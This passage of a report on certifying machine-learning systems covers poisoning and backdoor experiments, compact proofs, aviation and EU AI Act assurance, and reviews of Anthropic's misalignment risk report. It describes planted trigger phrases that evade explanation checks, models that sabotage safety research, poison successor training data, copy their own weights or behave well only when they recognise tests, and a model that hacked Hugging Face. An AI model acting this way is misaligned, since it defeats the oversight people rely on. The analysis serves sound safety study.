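| Share of widely forwarded messages poisoned | Accuracy | Coverage | Drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 89.9% | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| 15% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.11 | 66.1% |
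| 35% | 78.5% | 89.6% | 0.12 | 76.8% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 88.4% |

Accuracy rose as the attack grew stronger, because the phrase made the poisoned test data easier to classify. Drift was the only measure that gave any warning, but it never reached the limit of 0.20, so the model would have stayed inside the envelope at every strength of attack. A stricter limit would not solve the problem, because in the main experiment even the clean model trained on 4,000 messages had a drift of 0.13, higher than that of the poisoned models in the second and third rows.

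The explanation check did worse on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase, the attack's success rate rose from 39 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, while coverage stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. The explanations did not reveal the trigger either, because the researchers calculated them on texts that didn't contain it. They report this as a limit of their framework.

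They also found that the Telegram model's error rate rose from 13 per cent in January to 35 per cent by May. The model's average uncertainty, which can be calculated without labels, rose too, though the two were not perfectly correlated. Declining to answer the riskiest 30 per cent of messages cut the error rate from 29 to 23 per cent. Predictions can provide a warning after conditions change because the theorem limits only what testers can learn beforehand.

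### Evidence from outside the test data

The theorem shows that an authority needs evidence beyond predictions on the test data, but this evidence does not have to be an explanation. In the bridge example, a tester could set v to 1 and see what happens, without access to the weights. Shakhovska and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a model against such failures before deployment if its weights are secret, and they recommend audits at the developer's premises or by trusted third parties. Their argument assumes that testers only sample from the usual data. A customer who can choose the inputs can also test unusual ones, though guessing will rarely find a trigger that depends on an exact combination of many inputs.

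An engineer can use a verifier to check whether any value of v between 0 and 1 would change the decision about the damaged bridge. In the reliable model, the score stays at −5. In the compromised model, it ranges from −5 to 7, so the verifier returns a counterexample. The engineer gets a certificate for one model and a reason to reject the other without needing an explanation of how either works.

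Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless list certified robustness as a prediction-side guarantee, along with accuracy and calibration. This does not fit their own definition, which covers only outputs on the test data, because a robustness certificate also covers inputs near the test data. For a linear model, the smallest input change that can reverse a decision has a length equal to the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the damaged bridge, this is 5/5 = 1 in the reliable model and 5/13 ≈ 0.38 in the compromised one. The two models therefore have different robustness certificates, even though they agree on every test prediction.

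Randomised smoothing would also distinguish the models, because the noise it adds to the inputs makes v differ from zero. It uses only the models' answers to those noisy inputs. So even if a verifier counts as a form of explanation because it reads the weights, the models can be distinguished without one. The evidence only has to cover inputs that the test data lack. A verifier can miss these inputs too. If the engineer fixes v at zero because it never changed in testing, both models pass.

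Reading the weights is not always enough either. An explanation certificate based on sensitivities would miss the white-box undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. The second step of the bridge proof compares the suspect model with a reliable one, but an authority usually has only the suspect model and has to decide whether a weight of 12 on a fault signal is reasonable.

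An explanation helps with that decision. An engineer who learns that the model relies on the fault signal will recognise that a broken sensor is not evidence that the bridge is safe. The engineer can then write a property, for instance that a fault signal must never cause a closed bridge to reopen, and have a verifier check it for every combination of stiffness and damage in a stated range. The explanation helped the engineer find the property, but the proof would be just as valid if the engineer had found it another way.

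### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

An explanation can also make a proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the models were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of them.

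Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned. Gross and colleagues found that these models give each number in the list a share of their attention, and that this share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares. The 12 gets about 92 per cent of the attention in the list 3, 7, 10, 12, but about 53 per cent in the harder list 11, 11, 11, 12.

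They used this knowledge to prove lower limits on each model's accuracy. The table shows the average results for some of the 102 strategies they tried.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with an adjustment | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
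| Bound parts of the model separately, without it | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The simplified lists contain at most three different numbers. For the list 5, 9, 20, 7, the computer checks the simplified lists that use only these numbers, with 20 as the largest and 7 at the end, such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7. Because the model averages over the numbers it attends to, if neither 5 nor 9 alone makes the model answer wrongly, a mixture of them cannot either. The guarantee falls to 95.3 per cent partly because, when a simplified list fails, the proof counts every list that depends on it as a failure, even those the model gets right.

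The shortest proofs assume the worst for each part of the model separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 for one number and 10 and 0 for another. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. Researchers who know that the second part depends mainly on the number can add its average for each number to the first part before looking for the lowest values. In this example, this gives the correct total of 10. In the experiments, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

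A certificate therefore does not logically require an explanation, since checking every list gives the best guarantee without any understanding of the model. But this is possible only because there are so few lists. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-token prompts. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), useful bounds from compact proofs generally require an explanation of the mechanism. That is plausible for accuracy over a huge set of inputs, but verifiers proved narrower properties of the ACAS Xu networks without such an explanation.

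A mistaken explanation cannot make such a proof false, only weaken its guarantee, because the computer also calculates how far the real model may depart from the explanation. The strength of the guarantee is a stricter test of an explanation than whether people find it convincing. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this test to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from those explanations alone. With their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and the proof ran three times faster than checking every input.

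### Accumulated errors

Gross and colleagues could not make their proofs much shorter because the allowances for small errors added up. An explanation leaves out details that look like noise, but a proof must allow for those details combining in the worst way. If 100 parts of a model each add an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof without further information about the errors must allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They had no short description of why the real errors did not build up. They could have calculated the combined error exactly, but that would have made the proof longer again.

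The problem is much worse in a language model with many layers. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) divides TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, into its 22 blocks and produces a replacement and a certificate for each. The certificate records how closely the replacement's outputs match the original's on a set of prompts. It also includes digital fingerprints of the files, so that outsiders can check that they have the right ones and repeat the measurements. A block passes if at least 94 per cent of the replacement's outputs are within 0.01 of the original's and the replacement has almost no effect on the model's prediction error.

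With all 22 replacements in place, the model's perplexity on ten difficult prompts was almost exactly the same as before, 253.16. This is unsurprising because Andric copied each block's weights into its replacement. The differences come only from numerical details of running the copy. A copy reproduces a block's behavior but doesn't explain it, and Andric acknowledges that somebody would still have to work out what the weights mean.

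Andric also proved, with the proof checker Lean, how errors in the blocks combine. If εᵢ is the largest error in block i, and Lⱼ is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much block j can magnify a difference in its input, then

total error ≤ the sum over all blocks of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for every later block j)

For the five blocks that Andric examined, the upper bounds on L were between 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, then according to the formula, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁰ by the end. The largest observed error was about 2.

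The theorem also requires each εᵢ to hold for every input, but Andric measured it only on the chosen prompts, which total 251 tokens. Andric wrote these prompts by hand rather than sampling them, so the certificates give no statistical guarantee about other prompts either and are best understood as records of repeatable tests.

### Proofs about parts of language models

Researchers have since proved more by choosing smaller targets. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt the part of a GPT-2-sized model that decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. To make this part easier to verify, Somani removed the normalisation steps, replaced the relevant attention heads (the components that move information between words) with short programs, and retrained only the parts that pass on the programs' results. The final circuit has three connections.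 In about 67 seconds, a solver proved that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to its final internal values would not alter the answer.

The proof covers the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. Somani had first looked for small circuits inside the trained model, but none was exact beyond the examples used to find it. For the similar task of closing brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact, which hardly simplifies the model.

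A certificate can also test an explanation of one component. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. The first head behaved as expected on all 60 and the second on 36. When the researchers allowed every number in the model's representation of the sentence to change by up to 0.0005, they could still certify the first head's behaviour on all 60 sentences, but the second head's on only one. The description "repeated-word detector" is therefore much more reliable for the first head, which researchers might miss if they looked at only a few examples.

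Nobody has extended such proofs to an explanation of a complete language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. The bounds are informative for single layers but not for a full model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also certify only how well interpretable substitutes match individual layers of a language model, because verifiers cannot yet handle all the layers together.

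### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, even by accident. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate by assuming that parts are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. For the model that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits.

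ARC measures the quality of an explanation by how much surprise remains once someone has it. Its example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

- With no explanation, each of the 256 results could have gone either way, so the surprise is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of 107.
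- The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Describing the full pattern costs 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not expect explanations to be proofs in general. An authority could not accept a heuristic estimate as a certificate in the usual sense, because it is neither a proof nor a statement with a known probability of error, and new information can overturn it. The estimate could still help an authority decide where to look for problems.

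Assuming that unexplained parts are unrelated is also risky if someone has deliberately hidden a connection between them, as in a backdoor. ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is training, so that it can account for how any hidden structure arose, but this would require the developer's cooperation. A follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), estimates a network's average error with less computation than running it on random inputs. The networks it studies are simple and untrained, with random weights. They suit the method well because they have not yet learned any structure that an explanation could miss.

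## What aviation guidance, EU law and a frontier-model review ask for

Nobody can yet prove much about a complete language model or a large neural network that processes camera images, so authorities and companies rely on records, tests and expert judgement to decide whether to use one. The table compares how they do this in European aviation, under the EU's AI Act and in outside reviews of "frontier" models, the most capable ones that AI companies build.

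| | Aviation | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Frontier-model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The data, training and finished network meet requirements under stated operating conditions | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Catastrophic risk is low |
| Who judges | The aviation authority | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body | The developer, with comments from an outside reviewer |
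| What counts as an explanation | Technical evidence for engineers and investigators, timely information for crews | Instructions for the organisation using the system, main reasons for the person affected | A written argument about risk |
| Status in December 2026 | Guidance and a proposed rule | Law, but the main requirements start in 2027 and 2028 | Largely company policy |

### Traceability and learned weights

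DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, relies on traceability. For critical software, the developer links each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check it. The links must also work in reverse, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended.

Suppose a requirement limits a command x, which lies between 0 and 1, to at most 0.5. A programmer would write "if x is greater than 0.5, return 0.5", and a reviewer could trace the requirement to that line. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain Reluplex, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), computes the same output, but neither neuron implements the limit alone. Without the second neuron there is no limit, and without the first the output is wrong for every x above 0. A reader can still work out what two neurons do together, but each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, all adjusted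 together in training, and no engineer could trace any one of them to a requirement.

The program that runs a network is easy to trace, because it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A few tests exercise every line, whatever advice the network gives. DO-178C also has rules for checking stored values separately from the code, but these suit values that are individually meaningful, such as an aircraft's fuel capacity, rather than a network's weights. A developer could therefore trace the whole program and learn almost nothing about whether the network's advice is good.

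### Learning assurance

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in a paper that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, and that the behaviour depends on the data and the training. The agency's substitute is learning assurance, which requires a developer to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished network performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required.

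For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the work might go like this:

1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility, and writes requirements for the network within them.
2. They collect and label images, and show that these cover all the conditions.
3. They train the network, record the settings they used, and test it on images kept apart from training.
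4. They convert the network into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, often with rounded weights, and repeat the tests in case the conversion has changed its answers.
5. People who did not do the original work check the data, the training records and the results.
6. Once the system is in service, the operator watches for unfamiliar inputs and falling performance.

Traceability is weaker here because a requirement is traced to a set of images and a test result. Suppose the network may miss at most one runway in 1,000 when there is snow. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 independent snow images without a miss. If snow appears in 2 per cent of landings, a random sample would need about 150,000 images to include that many. The developer will probably collect extra snow images deliberately, and must then correct for the excess when calculating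 the overall failure rate.

EASA advises authorities to ask how the developer selected, labelled and protected the data and verified generalisation and robustness. It also advises them to work out what documents, audit access and test evidence they need. Access matters because some certificates, such as those against poisoned data, require more than the finished weights.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much people rely on the system. EASA suggests that an AI tool used in development may need no approval of its own if someone independently verifies everything it produces. For example, an engineer could use an unreliable language model to write a proof about a network if a trusted program then checks the proof. But if the engineer used the model to decide which test failures to ignore, and nobody checked those decisions, it would need approval at a level that matched the risk.

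### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA refined its guidance on learning assurance and explainability in a March 2024 concept paper. The guidance separates explanations by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, while operational explainability is for the people who use the system during a flight.

An engineer working on the runway camera might study heat maps for thousands of images to check whether the network relies on the runway's edges or on the grass around it. An investigator needs a recording of the camera's images and the network's outputs. Neither would help a pilot on final approach. At 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 360 metres while the pilot spends five seconds reading an explanation. The pilot mainly needs to know how confident the system is and whether it is operating outside its approved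 conditions.

Much of what a crew needs therefore depends on properties a developer can test. A confidence display is useful only if the network is calibrated, and a warning about unfamiliar conditions only if the monitor rarely misses them. The engineers' explanations are harder to assess, because a convincing heat map may not be faithful. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little.

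The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asks for more. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers black-box systems unsuitable for such applications because nobody can follow how they turn inputs into decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every deep network, including the ACAS Xu networks, despite the proofs about them. The association has a stronger case on accidents, because investigators can reproduce a wrong answer from a recording, but if they cannot find its cause, they cannot tell which other situations would produce it.

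### The rule proposal and the joint standard

This guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA published a proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the rule is meant to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The Act leaves most of aviation to the sector's own rules, so an aircraft manufacturer would meet those requirements through EASA.

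EASA divides AI into four levels by the human's role. At level 0 the AI only processes information, at level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention at the time. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA issued a draft for consultation that extends its guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

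Developers also need a technical standard that describes acceptable methods. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is preparing one with its American counterpart SAE, as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have to interpret it without the official examples. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is also due in mid-2027.

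The working group's stated aims include a common-sense approach to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That phrase could mislead an authority. Training usually involves random numbers, but a finished network like those in ACAS Xu gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Certification is difficult because people cannot predict the output without running the network.

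EASA's September paper names no learned component that the agency has approved for use on an aircraft. It describes drone operations, predictive maintenance, and assistance to crews and air traffic controllers as uses the industry is exploring. FOR-DEC AI, the cockpit assistant that Ryan describes, helps crews compare options and was a finalist in a competition at an EASA conference. Its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions.

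### Attacks named in Article 15

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including many that help decide on jobs, education, migration or credit. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

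This list closely matches the properties that researchers try to certify, but a "measure" is much less than a certificate. The table shows the values a developer would have to specify to offer a certificate, none of which Article 15 sets.

| Attack | Available evidence | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Certificates from voting ensembles or Abstract Gradient Training | The number of corrupted examples |
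| Model poisoning | Mostly scans for known kinds of backdoor | The kinds of backdoor, with the rates of misses and false alarms |
| Adversarial examples | Formal verification or randomised smoothing | The size and kind of change to the input |
| Confidentiality attacks | Differential privacy | The value of ε, and whether it protects a record or a person |

Two developers could both report using differential privacy, one with ε = 1 and the other with ε = 8. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the first guarantee limits an attacker to identifying about 0.3 per cent of members, while the second permits an attack that identifies nearly all of them. An assessor who checked only whether a privacy measure existed would treat the two systems alike.

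### Who checks conformity

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, in which a developer shows before sale that a system meets the requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, the developer carries out this assessment alone. Biometric identification systems can need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, particularly if the developer has not fully applied the official standards. AI in an already regulated product generally goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product.

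Where a notified body is involved, it can examine the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This order makes sense when checking for poisoning, because the data and the training procedure provide more information about it than the weights do. It makes less sense for robustness, because most verifiers need the weights, and testing the model from outside gives much weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

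Self-assessment differs from the aviation approach that Huang and colleagues had in mind, where a manufacturer must convince an authority. A company that assesses its own credit model must document its tests, and regulators can inspect the documents later, but the company doesn't have to convince any outsider before it uses the model.

### A right to an explanation

When an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a refused loan even if an employee made the final decision. It does not cover most medical image readers, because they are not on the list and count as high-risk only as medical devices. Article 13 separately requires developers to give the organisations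 that use their systems enough information to interpret the output.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for an explanation under the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

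The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an agency could state how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

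The lender's network from the section on explanations shows how this could work. It calculates 2 × income + 2 × ReLU(savings + record − 1) and approves a score of at least 2. An applicant with an income of 0.5, savings of 0.5 and a repayment record of 0.8 scores 1.6, so the lender refuses the application. The lender could tell the applicant that raising either income or savings to 0.7 would have led to approval. Anyone with access to the network can check each statement with a single run.

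Such statements are faithful and easy to understand, but incomplete. Raising income and savings by 0.1 each would also have been enough, and the lender decides which of these changes to mention. The statements also describe only the network that made the decision. If the lender retrains it next month, an applicant who has saved the suggested amount may still be refused.

Neither text explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful to the network. The court's reference to the principles "actually applied" suggests that a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy the data protection rule, and a future court could read "meaningful" in Article 86 the same way. A bank that relied on LIME or SHAP might then have to show that the method's explanations were faithful to its model.

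### Dates and standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Article 15 but does not name Article 86. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so the Article 86 right probably has little effect before December 2027. The data protection right that the court interpreted already applies.

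One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Authorities will presume that a system that follows an officially recognised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A standard could settle questions that Article 15 leaves open, such as how to measure robustness, though it might still let each developer choose what result is acceptable.

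### The missing failure rate

Levy and Perl, whose proposed certificates use the RoMA sampling method, object that regulators demand safe systems without stating an acceptable failure rate. The Act states no such rate. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the developers choose those thresholds themselves. For a credit model, the developer also runs the test and declares that the model has passed.

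No single number could suit every system the Act covers, and a failure rate means little without an operational profile, as the underwater robot example showed. Aviation's well-known figure of one in a billion limits catastrophic failures of aircraft systems per flight hour, but its treatment of software is less numerical. DO-178C assigns software a level based on the harm a fault could cause and requires more checks at higher levels, but it does not require measuring the software's failure rate.

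The criticism is nevertheless a good argument for setting numbers separately for each use. A standard for one kind of system could state the highest acceptable failure rate, the conditions of use and the confidence required. The Swedish breast-screening researchers did something close to this when they designed their trial to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. They had to state this limit, which others could dispute, before they saw the results.

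### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

AI companies largely set their own standards for catastrophic risk from frontier models. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports under a policy it wrote itself. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to that policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

One part of the report concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument, which as of 15 July 2026 covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The report considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying its own weights to outside computers. The table gives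 the main claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of these claims depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. If a model cannot hide misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that there is none. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the model then passes every test. The expert's estimate falls to about 1 per cent if the tests would expose nine in ten such models, but only to about 8 per cent if they would expose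 two in ten.

The evidence in the summary is mainly behavioural. Anthropic tested the models in many scenarios, monitored their internal use and drew on experience with earlier models trained in similar ways. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned and found their misbehaviour easy to notice. That experiment is weak evidence about subtle misalignment, since a model better at hiding its misbehaviour would not have been easy to notice. According to the summary, Anthropic became less confident in this part of the argument after a model hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

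### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

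How long the low estimate holds depends on the reason for it. A proof about ACAS Xu remains valid until someone changes the network or its conditions of use. A judgement that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe is little evidence about its successor, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

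Another limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles one with a backdoor, because the behaviour that matters appears only outside the test. Interpretability can help by showing what a model represents internally during a test. In audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts received a high score, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

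These readings provide a worrying check on the behavioural tests, but they do not explain how the model works. They also leave open the most useful question, which is how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, and in which direction. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, which would make the results too favourable, or it might treat the situation as a game and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and repeating the tests, although this might disturb the model in other ways.

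### Access and redaction

The reviewers' access also limits what their conclusions can establish. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR had more access in 2025, when it reviewed a report on two earlier models. It received additional non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

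METR had much greater access for two November 2026 publications on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

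Greater access therefore gave METR better grounds for its judgement but left outsiders less able to check that judgement. Aviation authorities also see confidential documents. But they can refuse to approve an aircraft until the manufacturer supplies the evidence they ask for, whereas METR has no power to stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.
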